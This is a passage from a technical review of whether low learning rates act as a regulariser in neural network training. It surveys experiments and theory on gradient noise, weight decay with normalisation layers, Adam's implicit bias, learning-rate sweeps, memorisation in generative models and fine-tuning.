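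The argument needs a non-convex loss, because both runs would converge to the same solution on a strongly convex one. It also needs weight decay, which enters the theorem's objective as a penalty on the squared weights. In the proof, this penalty offsets the injected noise so that the random part of the weights stays the same size. The noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions, which is a simplification of real batch noise. The paper's main figure also comes from training with weight decay, so neither the theorem nor the figure is evidence about networks without explicit regularisers. In the figure, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 does better with an initial rate of 0.01 than with 0.1 until the rate first drops at epoch 60, after which the run that started at 0.1 overtakes the other.

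### The patch test

To test the idea on images, Li, Wei and Ma added a memorisable patch of 7 × 7 pixels to CIFAR-10, with slight differences between classes. During training, 20% of the images had no patch, 16% showed only the patch, and 64% combined an image with a patch. One network trained at a learning rate of 0.004 for all 60 epochs, while the other started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30. Li, Wei and Ma then measured both networks' accuracy on clean images, which have no patch.

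| Training set | Low rate throughout | High rate, then low |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images, no patches | about 83% | about 90% |
| 10,000 images, no patches | 65% | 76% |
| Patched images | 69.89% | 87.61% |

The patch lowered the low-rate network's accuracy by about 13 points and the high-rate network's by about 2. The low-rate network's accuracy of 69.89% was closer to the result for 10,000 images than to the result for all 50,000, as one would expect if the network had learned little from images with a patch. The low-rate network also learned the patch very early, while the high-rate network learned it only after the rate dropped.

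The test shows that the learning rate can change the order of learning and that this can reduce accuracy. But the researchers designed the patch and tuned its strength to avoid cases where both rates ignored it or both overfit to it. How much of the 7-point gap on ordinary images has the same cause depends on whether natural images contain patterns like the patch.

If a low learning rate hurts accuracy because it reduces gradient noise, adding noise should help. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, Li, Wei and Ma added Gaussian noise just before each ReLU activation in a network with an initial rate of 0.01. This raised its accuracy from 84.93% to 89.65%, while a network with an initial rate of 0.1 and no added noise reached 90.41%. The added noise shrank by 0.5% at every step, so less than 1% of it remained after a thousand steps. Early noise was therefore enough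 to close most of the gap, although this was a single run.

### The same reversal without noise

A high rate can also change the order of learning in a convex problem with no noise at all. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, gives an example with two weights and three training examples. Each input is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the labels are exact. With probability ¾, two of the three examples have the same input and the third has the other. If r₁ and r₂ are the errors in the two weights, and the first input is the one that appears twice, the losses are

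training loss = ⅔r₁² + ⅓r₂²

test loss = ½r₁² + ½r₂²

Suppose training stops when the training loss reaches a small value ε. The test loss is then 0.75ε if all the remaining error is in r₁, and 1.5ε if it is all in r₂.

Gradient flow, which stands in for a low learning rate, shrinks r₁ at twice the exponential rate of r₂. By the time it stops, nearly all the error is in r₂, which is the bad case. At η = 1.5, each step of gradient descent flips the sign of r₁ without shrinking it, and the first step reduces r₂ to zero. After the learning rate drops, gradient descent shrinks r₁ until training stops, and all the remaining error is in r₁, where it does the least harm.

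The advantage exists only because training stops early. Both runs would reach the true weights if they continued. In the section on early stopping, leaving a weak direction unfitted helped because that direction held mostly label noise. Here the labels are exact, so the weak direction contains only signal, and the slow run does worse by leaving it until last. With real data, whether leaving weak directions unfitted helps depends on how much signal and noise they contain.

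### Matching SGD without batch noise

If batch noise were essential, training on the whole dataset at every step should do clearly worse than SGD. Geiping and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the simplest comparison, SGD reached 95.70% accuracy and full-batch gradient descent reached 75.42%, which seemed to support the noise account. They then changed the full-batch training procedure step by step.

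| Training | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training with a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

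Gradient clipping kept the runs stable by shortening any update whose gradient was too long. The gradient penalty, which Smith and colleagues derived for small batches, was computed on fixed blocks of images and added to the loss. All the runs also used weight decay of 0.0005 and random data augmentation.

Longer training and clipping recovered more than 18 of the 20 missing points of accuracy and brought the training loss close to that of SGD, so most of the original gap was a failure of optimisation. The penalty and the higher learning rate recovered the rest. Adding the same penalty to SGD raised its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, as one would expect if SGD already had the penalty's effect.

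Random augmentation also adds noise, so Geiping and colleagues ran versions without it. On the plain images, the full-batch recipe reached 89.17%, against 84.32% for SGD at its default settings and 90.07% for SGD after retuning. On a fixed set of ten augmented copies of every image, the full-batch recipe reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD.

Batch noise is therefore not necessary for good accuracy on this task, but this is not evidence that a low learning rate regularises. The best full-batch runs peaked at a rate of 0.8, eight times the peak rate of the SGD run, and Geiping and colleagues avoided small rates because they slow training and weaken the implicit gradient penalty. The results do not show that a network can do without both the noise and explicit regularisers either, since the recipe that matched SGD relied on weight decay, augmentation and the added penalty. Smith and colleagues'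 experiment, in which repeated small steps on the same batches lowered accuracy, had also suggested that step size matters apart from the noise.

### Noise in Adam

Label noise leads Adam to a different kind of flat solution than SGD. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, analyse Adam without weight decay near the set of perfect fits. Adam drifts along this set over on the order of 1/η² steps, as SGD does. SGD reduces the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, whereas Adam reduces the sum of their square roots. Diagonal entries of 8 and 0 have the same sum as 4 and 4, but their square roots add up to 2.8 instead of 4. So Adam favours curvature concentrated in a few weights.

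Whether this helps depends on the problem. In a diagonal linear network with 10,000 coefficients, 50 of them non-zero, Adam's test loss dropped abruptly towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the dataset grew. In matrix factorisation, Adam ended with a higher test error than SGD despite a similar training error, because it does not favour low-rank solutions.

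Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, find that over shorter runs Adam can even favour sharper regions. Its memory of past gradients changes each update by a correction proportional to η. Without batch noise, the correction works like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient entries, multiplied by

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

where β₁ and β₂ set how long Adam remembers gradients and squared gradients. At the common values of 0.9 and 0.999, this is 9 − 999 = −990. The negative sign means that Adam moves towards steeper, sharper regions. Batch noise adds a term that opposes this one and grows as the batch shrinks. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, raising β₂ makes the overall bias towards flat regions weaker for large batches and stronger for small ones. The switch comes at a batch size of about twice the ratio between the total variance of single-example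 gradients and the squared length of the full gradient.

Their experiments agree with the predicted direction. When they trained a small transformer on the text dataset WikiText-2 until it overfitted, raising β₂ mostly improved the best validation result at small batch sizes and worsened it at large ones. The effect of β₂ on sharpness reversed in the same way in a language model with 280 million parameters, trained on about 25 billion tokens with weight decay. The formula also implies that, with large batches and the usual settings, a lower learning rate weakens a bias towards sharpness, so in this case a low rate, rather than a high one, could regularise. This remains a prediction, because the experiments tested the effect of β₂ and batch size, not learning rate.

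With SGD, training at a low enough learning rate follows nearly the same path as full-batch training. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this does not hold for Adam. Its analysis approximates Adam with steps that use only the signs of each batch gradient. Suppose nine batches give a weight a gradient of −1 and a tenth gives it +19. The average is +1, so a full-batch step lowers the weight. Steps on the separate batches raise it nine times and lower it once, all by the same amount, so it rises overall. A smaller η shrinks these steps but does not change their overall direction.

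Tang and colleagues prove that batch size can decide whether a network generalises. In their model, every image contains a feature that indicates its class, along with noise specific to that image. A small convolutional network trained with Adam and weight decay fits all the training images at any batch size they consider. Its test error is close to 50% with large batches, which is no better than guessing, but close to zero with small ones. Small batches help because the shared feature gets an update from every batch, while the noise in any one image gets an update only once per epoch. No reduction in the learning rate makes up for too large a batch in this model. On CIFAR-10, the test error of two standard networks also rose sharply once the batch size passed a critical value.

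## Normalisation layers and missing weight decay

Many experiments on gradient noise and high learning rates used weight decay, so their results may not hold for a network without explicit regularisers. This matters most in networks with normalisation layers, where removing weight decay also changes how fast the network learns at a given learning rate.

### The loss ignores the length of the weights

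Batch normalisation takes the sum that enters each hidden unit, subtracts its average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Layer normalisation does the same across the units of a layer, one example at a time. If all the weights feeding the layer double, the sums, their average and their standard deviation double too, and the normalised values stay the same. The loss therefore depends on the direction of those weights but not on their length, a property known as scale invariance:

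L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0

Moving along w leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient g has no component along w and is orthogonal to it. The gradient also shrinks as the weights grow. At 2w, a step has to be twice as long to turn the weights through the same angle, so the gradient there is half as long. Both facts hold for every batch, and with Pythagoras they give the effect of one SGD step without weight decay:

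‖wₖ₊₁‖² = ‖wₖ‖² + η²‖gₖ‖²

The weight norm ‖w‖ can only grow. Each step rotates the weights by an angle of about η‖g‖/‖w‖, and ‖g‖ is proportional to 1/‖w‖, so the angle is proportional to η/‖w‖². This ratio is the effective learning rate, and it falls whenever the norm grows.

Not every layer has this property. According to *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026), every layer of a ResNet except the last feeds directly into normalisation. In the GPT language model tested there, only the matrices that compute attention queries and keys do.

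### The learning rate falls by itself

Suppose the weights w start at length 1 and the gradient has length 1 whenever w does. Each step then adds η²/N to N = ‖w‖², so after k steps N is about √(1 + 2η²k).

| Steps | Effective rate, η = 0.1 | Effective rate, η = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.0099 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.0091 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0058 | 1.2 |
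| 100,000 | 0.00224 | 0.00218 | 1.02 |

Both effective rates eventually approach 1/√(2k), regardless of η. After 10,000 steps, the training times ηk are 1,000 and 100, but the effective rates add up to only about 132 and 73. At η = 0.001, the effective rate would still be 0.00099 at that point, so a very low rate does stay low for the length of an ordinary run. In a real network, the gradients also shrink as the network fits its data, which slows the growth of the weights and preserves more of the difference between rates.

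Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, point out that only the ratio ‖w‖²/η matters for weights followed by a normalisation layer. Without weight decay, cutting η a hundredfold has exactly the same effect as starting with weights ten times as long.

Scale invariance also weakens the 2/η limit on sharpness. Let ρ be the curvature in these weights when their length is 1. At length ‖w‖ the curvature is ρ/‖w‖², so gradient descent is stable once

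‖w‖² > ηρ/2

With ρ = 300 and η = 0.1, stability requires a squared length above 15. Without weight decay, an unstable run keeps lengthening its weights, so a direction that was too sharp can eventually become stable. A high learning rate can move the run to a different direction before then, but it cannot permanently rule out the original one.

Weight decay, by contrast, can make training unstable in normalised networks. In *Weight-norm Criticality*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) trained fully connected networks on MNIST with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither. Stronger decay caused sudden jumps in the training loss only in the normalised networks, where it shrank the weights and so raised the curvature of the loss.

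### The balance that weight decay creates

Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ) at each step. This removes about 2ηλN from the squared length, while the gradient adds η²G²/N, where G is the gradient's length when the weights have length 1. The two effects cancel when

N = G√(η/(2λ)), which gives an effective rate of √(2ηλ)/G

The gap between N² and its balanced value shrinks as e^(−4ηλk), so reaching the balance takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. For G = 1 and λ = 0.0005, a rate of η = 0.1 gives an effective rate of 0.01, and 1/(ηλ) is 20,000 steps, or about 51 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128. At η = 0.001 the effective rate is 0.001, and 1/(ηλ) is two million steps, or about 5,100 epochs. Cutting the nominal rate a hundredfold thus lowers the effective rate only tenfold, but reaching the balance takes a hundred times as many steps.

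Li, Lyu and Arora conjectured that the network's predictions also take about this long to settle into a state that depends only on the product ηλ, which they call the intrinsic learning rate. To test this, they trained five 32-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different random schedules for 500 epochs and then gave them all the same η and λ. The networks converged to the same training and test accuracy. After they lowered the learning rate at the end and removed weight decay, all five networks reached about 95%.

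Li, Lyu and Arora also ran SGD with momentum at a rate of 0.001 for 5,000 epochs before lowering it further. The network matched the test accuracy of a standard run that started at 0.1. In runs without momentum, settling at a smaller ηλ gave higher accuracy after the last drop, and they suggest that this regularises more strongly but takes much more time. In these experiments a low learning rate appears to regularise beyond early stopping, but the networks had both weight decay and data augmentation.

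Without weight decay, there is no balance to reach. Li, Wang and Yu (2022), in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, proved a version of the conjecture for runs that start near a connected set of perfect fits. They also showed that SGD without decay drifts along the same path exponentially more slowly. In the limit of small η and λ, k steps with decay correspond to

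(e^(4ηλk) − 1)/(4ηλ)

steps without it. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 40,000 steps with decay, or about 100 epochs, correspond to about 15 million without, or 38,000 epochs. The drift matters for accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 runs, training and test accuracy levelled off within 100 epochs, but the accuracy after a drop in the learning rate kept improving long afterwards.

In a fully scale-invariant network, a rising learning rate can replace weight decay exactly. Dividing the weights at step k by (1 − ηλ)ᵏ undoes the shrinking caused by weight decay without changing their direction. The rescaled run matches one without decay whose learning rate grows by a factor of (1 − ηλ)⁻² per step. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the rate grows tenfold every 59 epochs. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, proves a general form of this equivalence and uses it to inflate the weights without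 changing the test error. Measures that depend on the size of the weights therefore fail in such networks.

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, describe the state that training settles into with a temperature, which measures how widely noise spreads the weights. Under a simplified noise model, the temperature is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so at any fixed learning rate it goes to zero as the weight decay does.

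### Image networks: decay keeps the noise alive

Weight decay can also matter without scale invariance. Without decay, the weights of a network trained with cross-entropy keep growing once it classifies every training image correctly, and the gradient noise fades with the loss. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that decay helps by stopping this growth. At a high learning rate, the loss then levels off above zero and the noise persists. They conjecture that the average of the noisy run approaches a stationary point of

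L + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J‖²

where σ is the scale of the noise and ‖J‖ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image benchmark, without data augmentation or momentum. After 250 epochs, they lowered the learning rate to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but only those that had begun at a high learning rate reached the best test error, so weight decay alone cannot explain the benefit. The loss also levelled off in a convolutional network without normalisation layers.

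Across many combinations of η and λ, test error again depended mainly on their product and was lowest at an intermediate value. By contrast, Li, Lyu and Arora found that a smaller product did better, although they used data augmentation and trained for thousands of epochs. The evidence for the ‖J‖ penalty is also mixed. When D'Angelo and colleagues averaged the weights over the run, higher rates gave a smaller ‖J‖, as they had predicted, but the order reversed when they lowered the rate instead of averaging.

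### Language models: decay changes the effective rate

A language model usually sees each piece of text about once, so it has little chance to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters for 50,000 steps and found almost no generalisation gap, even without weight decay. Decay still lowered the final training loss. Adam's steps do not shrink as the weights grow, so its effective learning rate is η/‖w‖ rather than η/‖w‖². The researchers trained a model without decay, setting its learning rate at each step to match the effective rate of a run with decay, and the two loss curves matched throughout. This required 32-bit arithmetic, because the run without decay diverged in the 16-bit format that most people use for speed.

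Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed this with more precise measurements. After they matched the effective learning rates, the loss of a run without weight decay differed from that of a run with λ = 0.1 by 0.0048 on average. Changing only the random seed in a similar model changed the loss by 0.011 or more. They also found that scale invariance cannot be the whole explanation, because fixing the gains of the normalisation layers made the model more scale-invariant but the match worse.

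Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, keep the weights at a fixed length instead of using weight decay. Models of 1.2 billion parameters trained with Adam and weight decay needed 20–30% more training text to match the loss of this method combined with the Muon optimiser. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tuning the Beam language model with separate searches over the effective learning rate and the final weight norm, rather than a joint search over the learning rate η and weight decay λ.

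### Low-rank weights

Some researchers have proposed that SGD keeps networks simple by making their weight matrices low-rank. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, show that this bias depends on weight decay. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a matrix of rank 1, so a batch of b examples contributes a rank of at most b. Weight decay makes old updates fade exponentially, which leaves the weights close to a sum of recent ones. After enough steps, the weights, divided by their norm, are within ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

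b ln(2/ε)/(2ηλ)

Here λ multiplies the squared weights without the usual factor of ½. A lower learning rate raises the bound, and it is infinite without weight decay because updates never fade. With b = 6, η = 0.1, λ = 0.008 and ε = 0.3, the bound is about 7,100, which is informative for a layer 10,000 units wide. With the more common b = 128 and λ = 0.0005, it is about 2.4 million, too large to rule anything out.

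In experiments with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank of the weight matrices. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on rank, and in other architectures the learning rate had little effect either. Galanti and colleagues found that low rank mattered only marginally for generalisation, so a network trained at a low learning rate probably generalises only slightly worse because of its higher rank.

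Later work also finds that the decay has to be strong enough. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) proves that, at stationary points of the penalised loss, a smoothed measure of rank falls on average as λ rises. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that attention matrices in language models had nearly full rank at the default decay of 0.1, and that a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of one kind of attention matrix. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) compares four decay strengths, including zero, in fully connected networks. Only the strongest, 0.001, aligned the weights with the features they act on.

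Networks can also become low-rank without weight decay. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (2025) describes a theorem that most singular values of a deep linear network can shrink towards zero if the initial weights are small enough and the network is deep enough. Small initial weights produce the same bias in matrix completion, and a low learning rate preserves it.

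### What carries over to networks without decay

The language-model results apply best here, because a different learning-rate schedule can reproduce the effect of decay on the loss. But they concern training loss, so they are weak evidence about overfitting. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) conversely warns that much early work on weight decay, which used small image benchmarks where overfitting was the main concern, does not apply to modern problems.

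The finding that very long training at a low learning rate can match a high initial rate does not carry over to training without weight decay, because the run needs decay to reach equilibrium. The rule that accuracy depends on ηλ, the product of learning rate and weight decay, does not carry over either, because ηλ is then zero for every learning rate. The low-rank bias of SGD also disappears.

High learning rates probably keep some of their advantage in image networks without weight decay. Smith and colleagues found an advantage on Fashion-MNIST with neither weight decay nor data augmentation. But Li, Wei and Ma, Andriushchenko and colleagues, and Geiping and colleagues all used decay, so the gains they measured are a poor estimate for networks that don't. Without decay, any benefit from noise has to come mostly before the network has fitted its data.

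Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability occur with and without weight decay, but the sharpness values can differ. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.02, where the threshold 2/η is 100. With a decay of 0.02, the sharpness settled at about 80, although the simple correction for decay predicts 99.98. In convolutional networks, decay mainly damped the oscillations around the threshold. Sharpness measured with weight decay can therefore understate how sharp the same network would become without it.

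## Experiments with learning rates in trained networks

A middle learning rate usually gives the best test result when researchers train the same network at several rates. Some runs at low rates do worse because they have not finished training, so their results are weak evidence about regularisation. Others fit the training data completely and still do worse on the test data, which counts against the idea that a low rate regularises.

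### Language models after a fixed number of steps

*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports the most recent sweep without an explicit regulariser. The sweep covered three language-model designs at two widths each, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using Adam for 2,000 steps. The learning rates were 0.3, 1 and 3, on a scale that adjusts the step size to the width of the network. Each combination was run once without weight decay and once with a decay of 0.1.

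Without weight decay, the middle rate gave the lowest loss in all six networks. The lowest rate gave a loss 0.16 to 0.30 higher, the worst of the three in five networks. Adding weight decay changed the best loss by at most 0.4%. A low rate covers little training time in 2,000 steps, so this ranking mostly reflects how fast the networks learn at each rate. The runs are also a weak test of weight decay, which takes more than 2,000 steps to have its effect in the wider networks.

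*Depth Memory* (2026) reports much larger sweeps of the learning rate. For a standard transformer with 400 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text, the loss on held-out text was 2.563 at a peak rate of 0.0005, 2.544 at 0.001 and 2.547 at 0.002. With 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the losses were 2.255, 2.250 and 2.263. Halving the best rate raised the loss more than doubling it did for the smaller model, but less for the larger one. Language models hardly overfit text they see only once, so the held-out loss measures how much each model has learned, not how well a low rate prevents overfitting.

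### Image classifiers without explicit regularisers

Das and colleagues trained a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, momentum or data augmentation, so overfitting was possible in their learning-rate sweep. The rate fell smoothly from its initial value over 300 epochs, and they measured test accuracy at the epoch with the lowest validation loss. The table gives this accuracy in percent for three scales of the random starting weights.

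| Batch size | Starting scale | η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 74.3 | 85.0 | 81.1 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 65.4 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 84.1 |
| 128 | 1.0 | 67.5 | 75.6 | 84.8 |
| 128 | 2.5 | 58.6 | 64.3 | 77.2 |

The low rate does best in one row, with small starting weights and small batches. It leads 0.01 by only half a point, and the result for 0.01 comes from a single run, so the two are best treated as tied. Its lead of almost eight points over 0.1 is not regularisation, because at that batch size the networks trained at 0.1 reached an average training accuracy of only 90.8%, whereas those trained at the lower rates fitted nearly every image. Someone who tunes the starting weights could thus use a low rate without losing accuracy, but the same rate does much worse with larger starting weights.

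Das and colleagues explain this dependence with a clock, the sum of η²/b over the training steps, which runs faster at higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes. Ignoring the fall in the learning rate during training, the clock reaches 0.0007 at η = 0.001 and b = 128, where accuracies at different starting scales are spread over 26.5 points. It reaches 4.7 at η = 0.01 and b = 16, where the spread is 9.7 points, and 7.3 at η = 0.1 and b = 128, where the spread is 8.1 points. The low-rate run would need almost two million epochs to reach 4.7, which explains why extending it to 5,000 epochs made little difference. The formula comes from simpler models, and Das and colleagues use it only to organise their results.

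An explicit penalty improved test accuracy more than any change in the learning rate did. At η = 0.01 and b = 16, a small penalty on the squared weights raised test accuracy to between 90.3% and 90.7% at every starting scale. At η = 0.001, the best result with any penalty was 88.7%.

### Low rates with enough time to finish

Simon Prince's 2023 textbook compares learning rates in a network with two hidden layers, using 4,000 training and 4,000 test examples from MNIST-1D, a set of short artificial signals that stand in for handwritten digits. Each run takes 6,000/η steps, where η is the learning rate, so all runs cover the same training time (η times the number of steps). Large rates gave better test performance than intermediate or small ones. An article on gradient descent by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, reproduces the sweep and attributes the result to the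 gradient penalty that finite steps add, but the sweep would look much the same if gradient noise were the cause.

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, matched the training loss instead. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 and rescaled its weights to a fixed length after every step. In a network with normalisation layers, this keeps the effective learning rate constant without weight decay. They found three regimes. At low rates training converges to a perfect fit, at medium rates the loss hovers above zero, and at very high rates the network learns nothing.

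Among the learning rates that converged within 200 epochs, test accuracy rose steadily with the rate. To check that training time was not the cause, the researchers trained networks at rates near the boundary of convergence until the training loss fell to 0.001, for up to 20,000 epochs. Higher rates still gave better test accuracy, but the number of epochs needed rose sharply with the rate. Since all these runs reached the same training loss, the higher rates regularised the networks in this experiment.

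The best results came from training for 200 epochs at a rate just above the boundary, then for another 200 at a low rate. After such a start, it hardly mattered which low rate was used. Starting much further above the boundary lost the advantage, unless the rate was lowered in two stages. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) had also found that performance was often best at large rates, and its theory predicts that the range of useful large rates is narrow.

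Sadrtdinov and colleagues also studied what the networks learned. They built a dataset with 16 features, each of which was enough to classify an example correctly. At low rates, networks relied slightly on every feature but not reliably on any, while near the best rates they specialised in a few. On CIFAR-10, networks trained at the best rates relied on patterns of medium fineness, which are important for recognising objects. This result conflicts with explanations in which a high initial rate favours patterns that are easy to fit, such as the one behind Li, Wei and Ma's patch test. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that a high rate can favour a more complex pattern if that pattern predicts the label better.

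In a more usual setting, with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, the best starting rates were again just above the boundary, and test accuracy reached about 95%. The boundary was harder to find because, with augmentation, the low-rate runs did not fit the training data completely.

### Sweeps over the ratio of rate to batch size

Gomez-Uribe (2022), in *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging*, trained a ResNet with 2.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10 until convergence, using momentum and a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve. He varied the initial learning rate, the batch size and the random seed, with at least three runs for each value of T = η/b, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. He also drew a new split of the 60,000 images into training and test sets for each seed. Plotted against T, the results from different learning rates and batch sizes fell on a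 single curve.

For small T, the generalisation gap in the loss closely followed

gap ≈ c₁/T + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Halving the learning rate at a fixed batch size therefore doubles the first term. The training loss in this range was about a hundredth of the test loss, and almost every training image was classified correctly, so the low-ratio runs had not simply stopped too soon. At much larger T, both test loss and test accuracy got worse again, and the training accuracy fell. The sweep is good evidence that a ratio can be too low, but it varied the rate and the batch size together, so it cannot separate the effect of large steps from the effect of noise.

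A high learning rate is also not the strongest way to get a flat solution. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Larger rates gave flatter solutions with competitive accuracy and little extra computation. An explicit penalty on curvature gave the highest accuracy in both architectures, but training took about four times as long.

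### When a generator starts to copy

A low learning rate might also delay when a generative model starts to copy its training examples. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, measured when a diffusion transformer learns a rule and when it starts to copy. Each image had 36 black or white pixels in six groups of six, and the rule was that every group must contain an even number of white pixels. They counted the rule as learned when over 90% of the model's generated images obeyed it, and copying as started when over 10% were exact copies of training images.

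One experiment trained a model on 4,096 images for a million steps, using Adam without weight decay, at six learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.003. The model both learned the rule and started to copy earliest at 0.0001. Higher and lower rates delayed copying, but they also delayed or prevented learning the rule. Low rates therefore gave the same protection as early stopping, with the same risk that the model does not learn the rule. The sweep is also noisy. Of three repeated runs with this dataset size and rule, two learned the rule and one began to copy without learning it.

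A GPT-style model, which generates pixels one at a time, gave similar results when trained for 100,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.01. It learned the rule and started copying soonest at a learning rate of 0.0001, and it learned nothing at 0.001 or above. Increasing the weight decay to 0.3 gave the longest interval between learning the rule and copying, so in this model the explicit regulariser separated the two better than the learning rate did.

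### Noisy labels and small datasets

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from zero on reaching 113, and replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. With the whole training set in every batch, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the right ones. This happened with Adam, AdamW (Adam with weight decay applied separately), Muon and SGD, and also in a three-layer network on MNIST. Liu and Lu think that wrong labels receive a larger gradient per example early in full-batch training. One would expect networks to fit the right labels first, because they often fit typical examples before odd ones, and a slow run that ended early would then miss most of the wrong labels.

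In such a case, stopping early does not filter out the noise, so a low learning rate cannot help in that way. Explicit regularisation did help. With enough weight decay, networks of a given size could no longer memorise everything, and they often predicted the true answer for mislabelled examples. The experiment did not vary the learning rate systematically, and the default runs used a weight decay of 0.1.

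In other experiments with noisy labels, the effect of a lower learning rate depended on when the runs were compared. Kwag and colleagues compared runs at equal training time and found that a lower rate slowed the memorisation of wrong labels. In the tutorial by Wu and colleagues, the runs continued until they settled, and a lower rate led to a closer fit to the noise.

Small datasets make overfitting easier, but a low learning rate did not perform best on the 4,000 examples of MNIST-1D. Experiments by Wang and colleagues show why it may not help generative models either. Their model began copying training images after roughly 35 × N^1.14 steps, where N is the number of training images, or about 95,000 steps for 1,024 images and 460,000 for 4,096. The six-pixel rule took around 100,000 steps to learn, so with 1,024 images copying began first, and the model never learned the rule. Adding data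 delays copying without much effect on when the model learns the rule, whereas lowering the learning rate delays both.

### Fine-tuning a pre-trained network

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network on a new task, usually with little data. The starting weights are already good, so people usually choose a low rate to stay close to them. In *Transfer learning-based method for automated ewaste recycling in smart cities* (2026), for example, the best accuracy came from a rate of 0.0003 with SGD and momentum. But comparing final accuracies does not show whether the low rate helped by preserving what the network had learned or only by keeping training stable.

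The main risk is forgetting, where performance on the old task gets worse as the network learns the new one. A model with one weight shows how the learning rate and the amount of training affect forgetting. Suppose the best weight is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new task, training starts at 0, and both losses have a curvature of 1.

| Fine-tuning run | New-task loss | Old-task loss |
|---|---|---|
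| Before fine-tuning | 0.500 | 0 |
| 100 steps at η = 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.201 |
| 100 steps at η = 0.001 | 0.409 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 steps at η = 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.200 |

At 100 steps, the lower rate seems to prevent forgetting, but the network has also learned little of the new task. Once it has learned as much as the network trained at the higher rate, it has forgotten as much. In this model, as in linear regression, the training time ηk explains the difference at 100 steps. Showing that a low rate itself reduces forgetting would therefore require comparing runs at the same loss on the new task.

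In a deep network, the rate can matter separately, because a high rate can throw the weights out of the minimum where they started. Sadrtdinov and colleagues observed this when they changed the rate of a converged network and continued for 200 epochs on the same data. At the same rate or a lower one, the weights stayed in effectively the same minimum. A much higher rate moved them to a different one, with a region of higher error in between. More steps at the low rate would not have had this effect, since the gradient at a perfect fit is almost zero. The move improved test accuracy in their experiment, so staying close to the earlier weights was not an advantage there. (They did not change the task, so the experiment is not a measurement of forgetting.)

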